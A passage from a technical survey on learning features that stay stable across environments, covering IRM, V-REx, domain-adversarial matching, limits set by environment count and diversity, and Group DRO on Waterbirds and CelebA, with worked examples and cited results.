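Arjovsky and colleagues penalize the size of the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is optimal. The distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment would be a worse penalty, because it can be very large when the representation is nearly right. Suppose the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales the blood test, and $w = (1, 0)$. At $c = 0$ the distance is zero. At $c = 0.001$ the best classifier compensates for the scaling by giving the second feature a coefficient of about 909 in one environment and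 952 in the other, so the distance is enormous. The gradient instead shrinks smoothly as $c$ approaches 0.

There is still a loophole. Halving the features and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the gradient, so a network could drive the penalty toward zero without removing any spurious feature. The solution is to fix $w$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors a single number is enough, so they set $w = 1$ and let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

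$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the predictions there are underconfident or overconfident. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between low loss and stability, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

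One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each environment and split each batch into two halves.
2. Run the network on them, multiply its outputs by $w = 1$, and compute the losses.
3. In each half, compute the derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$. The product of the two derivatives is the penalty for that environment.
4. Add up the losses and $\lambda$ times the penalties, and update the network to reduce the total. The number $w$ stays at 1.

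Squaring a single noisy derivative would overestimate the penalty, because the squared noise adds to it. Derivatives computed on two separate halves of the data have independent errors, which cancel on average when the derivatives are multiplied. In Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight of the loss.

IRMv1 only approximates IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats the original problem, its scalar-classifier version, and IRMv1 as three separate objectives. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor can have a small penalty in training and still behave like an ERM predictor in environments far from the training ones. Researchers still build on IRM. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) notes that methods for graph data typically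 start from IRM, and *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies it to editing language models that also take images.

### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on an artificial version of the cow-and-grass problem. They started with MNIST, a set of grayscale images of handwritten digits, and labeled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Finally, they colored each digit red or green according to its final label, but gave some digits the opposite color, in a different proportion for each environment.

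| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Color agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

The design needs label noise because otherwise the digit's shape would determine the label, and ERM could reach zero loss by recognizing the digit. The noise makes color the better predictor in both training environments, and only the difference between 80% and 90% indicates that color is unreliable.

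A short calculation shows how the penalty uses that difference. A predictor that follows color with 85% confidence, the average of the two rates, has a cross-entropy of 0.51 in the first training environment and 0.34 in the second, for a total of 0.85. A predictor that follows shape with 75% confidence has a cross-entropy of 0.56 in each, for a total of 1.12, so ERM selects the color predictor. But the color predictor is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. Its derivatives with respect to $w$ are $0.087$ and $-0.087$, and their squares add up to 0.015. The shape predictor's derivatives are zero, so IRMv1 selects it over the color predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

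A real network can mix the two features, so the calculation doesn't settle what it will learn. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and obtained these average accuracies:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible stable predictor | 75% | 75% |

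The ERM network relied mostly on color, which alone would score 85% in training and 10% at test. The IRM network scored about 17 points lower than ERM in training but about 50 points higher at test. Its test score was still 6 points below that of the grayscale network, which was trained without color. The same IRM output also still meant something slightly different in each environment, especially when the output was extreme. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few examples had extreme outputs to estimate this difference well.

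This is good evidence that the penalty can work on images, but the experiment is about as favorable to IRM as possible, because the spurious feature is a single color, its relation to the label is the only thing that changes, and both labels are about equally common in every environment.

### When to apply the penalty

The timing of the penalty matters as well as its weight. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero et al., 2020) found that on Colored MNIST the penalty worked best when its weight rose sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the weight is high from the start, it pushes the network toward a constant output before the network has learned any useful features. If it rises too late, the network has already memorized the training labels, so the losses and their gradients are close to zero in every environment, and so is the penalty.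 Training with ERM alone eventually drove the IRMv1 penalty to nearly zero on Colored MNIST, so a low penalty late in training is no evidence that a network ignores color.

Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the weight when training accuracy starts to rise above accuracy on held-out data from the same environments, since this gap is a sign of memorization. The rule has the advantage of needing no test data. But they arrived at it by studying runs on Colored MNIST, and they say it needs confirmation on another task.

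### V-REx: equal losses in every environment

The color predictor also has a more obvious symptom of instability, which is that its loss differs between the two training environments. Krueger and colleagues penalize this difference directly. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of environments and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The training step is simpler than for IRMv1 because it needs only the loss of each environment. Between the color and shape predictors above, V-REx prefers shape once $\beta$ exceeds about 37.

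Training a network to use what is stable across environments is meant to prepare it for shifts larger than those seen in training. Group DRO minimizes the largest training loss, which protects against any mixture of the training environments. In Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in every such mixture, so the color predictor's loss never exceeds 0.51, compared with 0.56 for shape. Group DRO therefore still favors color, and its test accuracy was only 22.3% in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

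If the change between the two training environments continues in the same direction, the color predictor's loss rises by 0.17 for each fall of 10 percentage points in color agreement. The loss is 0.68 at 70% agreement and 1.72 at the test environment's 10%. The loss of 1.72 equals 8 times the loss in the first training environment minus 7 times the loss in the second. If a predictor has equal losses in both training environments, as the shape predictor does, every such extrapolation gives that same loss.

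Krueger and colleagues also tried minimizing the worst extrapolated loss directly, with a limit on how negative the weights can be. They found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% at test, within the margin of error of IRM's scores. They reused the hyperparameters of Arjovsky and colleagues, and they warn that their table includes scores obtained by tuning on the test set. These numbers therefore show what the penalties can achieve with good settings, which a user without test data may not find.

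V-REx may also raise the loss in the easiest environment to equalize the losses. This is appropriate when that environment is easy because a spurious feature works well there, but not when its examples contain less noise. Suppose that in the blood-test example only the noise in $Y$ varies between environments. Predicting from exposure then gives a different error in each environment, while using the blood test reading itself as the prediction gives an error of $N_2$, which has variance 1 everywhere. With a strong enough penalty, V-REx will predict from the blood test, which is an effect of $Y$ and which a broken machine would make unreliable. IRM would still predict from exposure, since the coefficient on exposure remains 1.

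Krueger and colleagues derive this failure themselves and confirm it in simulations. In one setup with unequal noise, the mean squared error of the coefficients on non-causal variables was 19.15 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. The same problem could arise if one hospital's patients are harder to diagnose than those elsewhere.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs changes between environments. If the relation between input and label is the same everywhere, using every feature already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM should do no better than ERM. V-REx still puts more weight on environments with high losses, which can help a network that is too small or has too little data to fit all of them well. Krueger and colleagues created three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades of color, and V-REx beat IRM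 on all three. But both methods were hard to tune. When the environments differed strongly, none of 340 random hyperparameter settings brought IRM above 50% accuracy, while 2.0% to 23.7% of settings did so for V-REx, depending on the variant.

The theory behind V-REx covers the case where losses are exactly equal across environments. Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model with constant noise in $Y$, a predictor with equal losses must use the causal coefficients if the environments include three different hard interventions on every input variable. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue in *Risk Variance Penalization* that the variance penalty lacked theoretical support, and they propose a slightly different penalty to address this.

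Other methods match gradients across environments, so an update that lowers the loss in one environment tends to lower it in the others. Bellot and van der Schaar, for example, penalize unequal gradients.

### Matching the distribution of the features

An older idea is to make the features look the same in every environment. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) develops it for domain adaptation, where there is labeled data from a source environment and unlabeled data from the target. The network has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier that predicts from the features which environment an example came from. The domain classifier is trained to predict the environment accurately, while the feature extractor is trained to make those predictions less accurate.

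*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a gradient reversal layer, which lets a single training step update the domain classifier to identify the environment and the feature extractor to hide it. The layer sits between the two and passes the features forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so the feature extractor is updated in a direction that makes the domain classifier's task harder. If training succeeds, the features no longer reveal the environment.

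Matching feature distributions across environments goes wrong when label proportions differ. Suppose half the animals are cows in one country and 90% are cows in another. If the features have the same distribution in both countries, the classifier must label the same share of pictures "cow" in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first country therefore labels half the pictures in the second "cow" and gets at least 40% of them wrong, even if a classifier based on shape would have been perfect in both. This limits accuracy there to at most 60%, although Arjovsky and colleagues claim a limit of 20% for the same proportions.

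*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves that every method of this kind has a minimum combined error when label proportions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that when the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error exceeds half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, a measure of how different they are. In the cow example, this lower bound is less than 8%, which is much looser than the direct count.

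The problem also appears in practice. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), Zhao and colleagues found that target accuracy on digit datasets rose quickly and then fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The effect was stronger when the label proportions differed more.

Even with equal label proportions, matching can leave a spurious feature in place. About half the digits in Colored MNIST are red in every environment, so matching does not rule out color. Matching the features separately within each label would detect it, because the share of red digits among those with label 1 is 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that this conditional matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST, but they point out that it fails if the mix of digits also changes, because the distribution of shapes within a label then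 changes too.

### Which relation should stay the same?

These methods require different things to be stable, and a good feature can satisfy one requirement while violating another. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, show that the right choice depends on the causal graph. They consider shifts in which a hidden common cause links the label to some irrelevant factor, such as the lighting in a photograph, and the strength of that link varies between environments. They prove that features unaffected by the irrelevant factor satisfy one of three conditions, depending on the graph:

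| What is equal across environments | Condition | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the features | $\Phi(X) \perp E$ | Domain-adversarial training | Predicting from the text of a product review whether readers find it helpful |
| Distribution of the features within each label | $\Phi(X) \perp E \mid Y$ | Conditional matching | Detecting an eye disease in a photograph of the retina |
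| Probability of the label given the features | $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$ | Invariant causal prediction, IRM | Diagnosing a disease from tests that measure its causes and effects |

Enforcing a condition that doesn't fit the graph can make a network rely more on the irrelevant factor. In the retina example, the disease causes the damage that the camera records. Damaged vessels should appear in the same share of sick patients' photographs at every clinic, but the share of patients who are sick may vary.

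That variation is enough to make IRM fail. Suppose a feature of the photograph is right for 75% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones at every clinic. Where half the patients are sick, a positive result means a 75% chance of disease. Where 90% are sick, it means a 96% chance. The best classifier based on this feature therefore differs between the clinics, so IRM's constraint rejects the feature even though it is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients at every clinic.

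Wang and Veitch propose weighting the examples so that each label makes up the same share of every environment, and then applying IRM. They report that people who use IRM already do this routinely, often without documenting it. On a simplified Colored MNIST, they found that changing the label proportions between environments was enough to make IRM fail.

It isn't always obvious whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. An animal's species affects how it looks in a photograph, which suggests using conditional matching or IRM with reweighting. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that in most image datasets the label is a human annotation, so the image causes the label, and the probability of the label given the whole image should be stable. In that case ERM also has a good chance of succeeding, given enough data and a large enough network. Their counterexample is an X-ray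 labeled by biopsy, where the label doesn't depend on anyone looking at the image. Choosing among these methods therefore requires knowing how the labels were produced, which can't be determined from the images alone.

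## When do the training environments fail to reveal the stable features?

Even a method that suits the causal graph can rely on spurious features if the training environments are too few or too similar to expose them. It can also fail when the environments are suitable, because the IRMv1 penalty is easier to satisfy than the constraint it replaces, and because finding the stable features may require an infeasible amount of computation.

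### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* works out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. Each example has a label $y$, which is $1$ or $-1$, and two kinds of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The stable features $z_c$ have the same parameters $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ in every environment. The features $z_e$ are spurious because their parameters $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment $e$. The network receives $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information. The analysis assumes unlimited data from every environment, so there is no sampling error.

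As an example, let $y = 1$ stand for a cow and $y = -1$ for a camel. Shape is the only stable feature, and grass and brightness are spurious. Each feature has variance 1 and the following mean:

| | Shape | Grass | Brightness | Grass + brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training country 1 | $y$ | $0.5y$ | $1.5y$ | $2y$ |
| Training country 2 | $y$ | $1.5y$ | $0.5y$ | $2y$ |
| New country | $y$ | $-0.5y$ | $-1.5y$ | $-2y$ |

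Neither grass nor brightness satisfies IRM's constraint by itself, but their sum does, because it has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both training countries. IRM minimizes the loss under this constraint, so it uses the sum as well as the shape. This gives 96% accuracy in both training countries, compared with 84% for shape alone. A linear ERM classifier learns the same rule if the two countries are equally large, because by symmetry it gives grass and brightness equal weight. In the new country, where both associations reverse, the rule's accuracy falls to 28%, while shape alone would still give 84%.

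A third training country could have exposed the sum. If grass and brightness both had mean $0.5y$ there, no weighted sum of the two would have the same relation to the label in all three countries. In general, each environment adds an equation that a combination of spurious features has to satisfy. With $E$ environments and $d_e$ spurious dimensions, $d_e + 1 - E$ dimensions of spurious information can remain, and none can once $E$ exceeds $d_e$. The paper proves that if $f$ and the representation are linear, then apart from degenerate cases the stable predictor solves the IRM problem if and only if

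$$E > d_e$$

With fewer environments, a predictor that ignores the stable features may satisfy the constraint and outperform the stable predictor in training. In the example, a predictor using only the sum of grass and brightness is right 92% of the time.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a number of environments that is sufficient, but that number grows with the number of input dimensions, such as pixels. A requirement that depends only on the number of spurious dimensions is weaker, though still hard to meet. Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions a set of photographs has, but the number is probably much larger than the number of countries or hospitals in the dataset.

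### A nonlinear predictor that looks stable in training

For nonlinear representations, the same paper constructs a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM conditions and yet fails like ERM. The construction has three parts:

1. Draw a ball around the center of each cluster of spurious features in the training data, large enough to contain almost every training example.
2. For inputs inside the balls, output only the stable features.
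3. For inputs outside the balls, output all the features, and apply the weights that ERM would have learned.

In high dimensions, very few training examples lie outside the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions, and balls whose radius is about 1.4 times an example's typical distance from its center, the paper's bound implies that fewer than 4 in a million do. The predictor therefore matches the best stable predictor on almost all the training data, and its gradient penalty is close to zero. But if the clusters in a new environment are far enough from those in training, nearly every example falls outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as the ERM predictor. If the new environment also reverses the spurious associations strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%. The paper gives similar results for V-REx and other alternatives to IRM.

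This theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. Similarly, many networks that fit a training set perfectly would predict nonsense on new data from the same distribution, yet trained networks usually do well on such data. The linear result is harder to dismiss, because the best solution to the IRM problem in that case uses the spurious features. More environments would help in the nonlinear case if they covered the whole range of future conditions, but the paper points out that ERM should then do just as well.

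### A penalty that spurious features can satisfy

The IRM constraint allows any function as the classifier, while IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying the network's output by a number would lower the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a small example where this difference matters, with Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its color. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Labels are $1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error.

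Let $a$ be the network's output when shape and color both indicate $1$, and $b$ its output when shape indicates $1$ and color indicates $-1$. For the opposite inputs, the outputs are $-a$ and $-b$. The penalty is zero when the output $\varphi$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(\varphi - Y)] = 0$ in each environment, which gives two equations:

$$0.74a^2 + 0.26b^2 = 0.70a + 0.10b$$
$$0.70a^2 + 0.30b^2 = 0.65a + 0.15b$$

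The coefficients of $a^2$ are the shares of examples in which shape and color agree. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$0.04(a-b)(a+b) = 0.05(a-b)$$

so either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. If $a = b$, the output ignores color, and the equations give $a = b = 0.8$ (or zero). This is the stable predictor that IRM would choose. If $a + b = 1.25$, they give $a \approx 0.956$ and $b \approx 0.294$, or the same two values swapped. The unswapped solution depends on color, but its penalty is zero and it has a lower training loss than the stable predictor, so a method that requires zero penalty selects it.

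| Predictor | Loss at 80% color agreement | Loss at 75% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Stable predictor | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero penalty, lowest training loss | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalty does not detect the problem because two errors cancel. In the second environment, the network outputs 0.956 for a group whose average label is 0.929, which is slightly too high, and 0.294 for a smaller group whose average label is 0.5, which is too low. Scaling all the outputs up or down would improve one group and worsen the other by the same amount. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would detect the difference from the first environment, where the average labels are 0.946 and 0.385.

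Adding environments doesn't remove the bad solution. The equation for each environment is linear in the rate at which color agrees with the label, so values of $a$ and $b$ that satisfy it at two rates satisfy it at every rate. More environments can help only by changing which solution has the lowest training loss. The stable predictor has the lowest loss if color disagrees with the label between 29% and 71% of the time on average. A larger penalty weight hurts here, because it moves the solution from ERM toward the predictor in the last row of the table.

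All three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time, even in the test environment. They differ only in confidence. The paper also reports experiments with networks trained on a Colored MNIST with these rates, where IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM in test loss. The calculation predicts that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM, but it did about as well.

Even an exact solution to the IRM problem can be the wrong choice when several features are stable. The paper constructs a case with two features that IRM can't use together. Each predicts the label by the same rule in every environment. The first has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments because the feature is informative more often in some than in others. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the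 second feature, but that feature's loss approaches 0.5 in the worst environments, the same as always predicting zero.

### Environments that are too similar

Two hospitals with the same equipment and the same kinds of patients add little to one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, quantify this in a linear model with $d$ input dimensions, of which $k$ are stable and $d-k$ are spurious. The label is a weighted sum of the stable features plus noise, with weights whose squares add up to 1, and each stable feature has variance 1. The spurious features are

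$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

where $\eta^{(e)}$ is independent noise, and only the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ differs between environments.

To define the separation $\gamma$, fix the values $x$ of the stable features and compute the average of each spurious feature $j$ in each environment. Let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest of these averages. Then

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\Big]}$$

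where $X_{\text{inv}}$ are the stable features. In the linear model this reduces to something simpler: $\gamma$ is the largest difference between environments in any entry of $\mu^{(e)}$.

If $\gamma = 0$ in this model, every environment has the same distribution of inputs and labels, so every feature, including the spurious ones, has the same relation to the label in all of them. No amount of data can identify the stable subspace, because the environment labels carry no information.

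If $\gamma$ is positive and the environments differ in every spurious direction, the critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments, and $k(d-k)$ is the number of parameters that specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of $d$ dimensions. The constant $C_0$ depends on the noise and on how evenly the environments cover the spurious directions. With fewer than $n^*/2$ examples per environment, every estimator has a large worst-case error. With more than $2n^*$, some estimator has a squared error of at most a constant times $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$, which falls as the number of examples $n$ grows.

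To compare a few diverse environments with many similar ones, suppose two studies each have two spurious features. The first study has three environments, with $\mu^{(e)}$ equal to $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The second has twelve, four each at $(0,0)$, $(0.25,0)$ and $(0,0.25)$. Suppose also that the first study needs 400 examples per environment and that $C_0$ is the same in both.

| | Three diverse environments | Twelve similar environments |
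|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Examples needed per environment | 400 | 1,600 |
| Examples needed in total | 1,200 | 19,200 |

The study with four times as many environments needs sixteen times as much data, because the total depends on $1/\gamma^2$ and the number of environments cancels out. Someone with money for one more hospital should therefore look for an unusual one.

$\gamma$ measures only the largest difference in a single feature, so a high $\gamma$ is not sufficient. Suppose the share of cows on grass varies a lot between countries, but everyone photographs cows with one type of camera and camels with another. Then $\gamma$ is large, but the camera still looks like a stable feature. The theorem therefore requires the differences between the vectors $\mu^{(e)}$ to span all $d-k$ spurious dimensions, which takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same number as in the Gaussian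 model. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrate such a case with 20 separate features, 4 of them stable, and only 4 environments. When they raised $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of stable features that their method identified rose from 20%, the level of random guessing, to 100%. Four environments can be enough here despite the 16 spurious features because an algorithm can test each feature separately. Such a test would also have rejected both features in the example with grass and brightness. But a network that learns its own features can combine them, and the combination of grass and brightness satisfied IRM's constraint.

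Their results on image benchmarks are weaker evidence. On Colored MNIST, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but ERM's also rose, from 54% to 76%. They set $\gamma$ by changing how much the environments differ in how often color disagrees with the label. If two equally large environments differ by 0.8 in this rate, color agrees with the label in only 40% to 60% of the pooled data, so ERM gains little from using it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the "high diversity" condition was one with less spurious correlation in training. IRM also outperformed ERM at $\gamma = 0$, where the environments are identical and reveal nothing about stability, so some of its advantage must have another source.

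Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows that in a model with one noisy stable feature and one shortcut, ERM follows whichever has the higher average correlation with the label in training, however much the shortcut's correlation varies between environments. Following the shortcut does harm only if the shortcut's correlation in the test environment falls below the stable feature's.

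However diverse the training environments are, they can't reveal a change that begins only outside their range. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* constructs a family of environments that varies continuously with one parameter. In this family, even infinitely many training environments from one part of the parameter's range don't identify the features that are stable over the whole range. The paper's positive results require the probabilities to be analytic functions of the parameter, which roughly means that their behavior in any small part of the range determines their behavior in the rest.

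### Sampling noise and the strength of the penalty

A limited sample can also make stable features look unstable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* starts with three environments from the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, in which shape predicts the label correctly exactly 75% of the time. IRM finds the stable predictor. The paper then imitates sampling error by changing the rates for shape slightly, to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and making similar changes for color. After these changes, the only predictor with zero penalty in all three environments is the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight can avoid this collapse because it tolerates small differences, but the right weight depends on the amount of data.

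Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, observed the same problem in training. They generated data with separate stable and spurious features and increased the penalty weight step by step for a range of methods. With 256 examples per environment, the networks lost their stable features at lower penalty weights than with 8,192. More data can therefore help even when the environments differ a lot, because the algorithm needs enough examples to verify that the stable features are stable.

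They also explain why a stronger penalty may not remove a spurious feature completely. Consider a feature whose coefficient $\beta$ is the product of two weights, as in a small two-layer network. If the penalty is proportional to $\beta^2$, training ends with

$$|\beta| = \frac{|a| - c}{m + \lambda s}$$

for any feature strong enough to be learned. Here $a$ is the average product of the feature and the label, $c$ is the strength of weight decay, $m$ is the average squared value of the feature, $s$ measures how much its relation to the label varies between environments, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. With $a = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and $m = s = 1$, the coefficient is 0.4 without a penalty and 0.04 at $\lambda = 9$. It never reaches zero at any finite $\lambda$. A penalty on the square of one of the two weights does eliminate the feature, in this case at $\lambda = 2.4$.

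The IRM penalty behaves like the first kind when $\beta$ is small. When $\beta$ is larger, other terms matter, so reliance on the spurious feature need not fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the general pattern also appeared in networks with nonlinear layers, though at different penalty weights. The penalties that separated stable from spurious features most cleanly used the true value of $s$ for every feature, and finitely many environments do not determine those values without further assumptions.

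Theory for small datasets doesn't remove these limits. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the loss in new environments, but the bound includes the distance between the training and test distributions, which doesn't shrink with more training data or better training.

### When the search takes too long

Environments can contain enough information to identify the stable features while every fast algorithm fails to find them. Zhou and colleagues prove a conditional version of this claim. They assume the existence of a prediction problem with four properties:

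- The label depends on the inputs only through one hidden direction $v$, which has few nonzero entries.
- A program can generate examples quickly without knowing $v$.
- A score computed from a polynomial number of examples distinguishes $v$ from other directions.
- No polynomial-time algorithm can find even a rough approximation of $v$.

Zhou and colleagues turn any such problem into a task with several environments by adding one spurious feature, whose relation to the label varies between environments. The separation $\gamma$ can be large, and two environments are enough. They prove that the stable direction is identifiable and that exhaustive search finds it from a polynomial number of examples, meaning a number that grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size. Any polynomial-time algorithm that found the direction to within a fixed accuracy from the same number of examples would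 contradict the assumption.

The result assumes that a problem with all four properties exists, which nobody has proved. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, which researchers widely believe to be hard. They state that the assumption doesn't follow from known results about that problem. They also show that one natural candidate is easy, because if the covariance between the inputs and the label points along $v$, estimating that covariance can reveal $v$.

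The spurious feature also doesn't make this problem harder. It is a separate input, and comparing its covariance with the label across environments identifies it. The hard part is finding $v$ among the remaining inputs, which would be just as hard with a single environment and no spurious feature. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about whether spurious features make learning harder.

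In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These simulations don't implement the hard problem from the theorem, and the standard setting has only 4,845 possible sets of 4 features out of 20, which a computer can easily check. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods suffice, for example when the correlations between spurious features and the label visibly differ between environments. They consider Colored MNIST and Waterbirds roughly of this kind, so computational hardness probably doesn't explain failures on those datasets.

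### When the label's own mechanism changes

So far, the relation between the stable features and the label has been the same everywhere. If a new treatment changes how often exposure to a toxin leads to liver damage, exposure is no longer a stable predictor, and collecting more environments only confirms this. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose to use whatever part of the relation survives. They look for a set of inputs $X_S$ for which

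$$P(Y^e = y \mid X^e_S = x) = \rho_y\big(x, \psi^e(x)\big)$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment, so labeled training data can determine it. The function $\psi^e$ may change, but it must not depend on the label, so that unlabeled inputs from the new environment are enough to estimate it.

The blood test can serve as an example. Suppose that among patients with a certain exposure, the reading averages 10 for those with liver damage and 4 for those without, at every hospital. A new hospital uses the new treatment, so the share $p$ of these patients who have liver damage is unknown. The average reading among them must be

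$$10p + 4(1-p)$$

If the hospital finds an average of 5.5, then $p = 0.25$. Here $\psi^e$ is the average reading, and $\rho_y$ is the rule that converts it into a probability. The hospital repeats this for each level of exposure and predicts the more probable label, without having diagnosed anyone.

Unlike the predictors in earlier examples, the method relies on the effect of liver damage on the blood test staying the same. The effect of exposure on the liver can change. If the new hospital's machine is broken, the calculation gives a wrong probability and does not reveal the fault. The average reading must also differ between patients with and without liver damage. With three possible labels, one such measurement is not enough, because two unknown probabilities require two equations. Goddard and Xiang get the second equation from a second stable effect of the label.

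Their algorithm searches for suitable sets of inputs across the training environments, and they report that it outperformed the comparison methods in simulations and on data from an optical device. Like Zuo and Wang's variable selector, it needs a batch of inputs from the new environment before it can predict. It also works with named variables, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs.

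## How are group labels used to raise accuracy on the worst group?

IRM and related methods have to use the differences between environments to infer which features are spurious. Group labels already identify the spurious attribute, so the remaining task is to keep the network from relying on it. Much of the research on this task uses the same two image datasets.

### Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-color task

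For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used forests as land backgrounds, and oceans and lakes as water backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between land and water.

In the CelebA task, the network predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. Nobody arranged this correlation: 24% of the women in the training set are blond, but only 2% of the men. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list the group sizes in the two training sets:

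| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

Gender is a much weaker shortcut for hair color than the background is for bird type in Waterbirds. Most women, like most men, aren't blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone. But the odds against blond hair are about 3 to 1 for a woman and 48 to 1 for a man, so a network that uses these odds needs about 15 times as much evidence from the hair itself to label a man blond as to label a woman blond.

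### Group DRO

Written out, the Group DRO objective of minimizing the worst group's loss is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \, \max_g \, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$.

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues propose keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. One step works as follows:

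1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the network's loss $\ell$ on that example, multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

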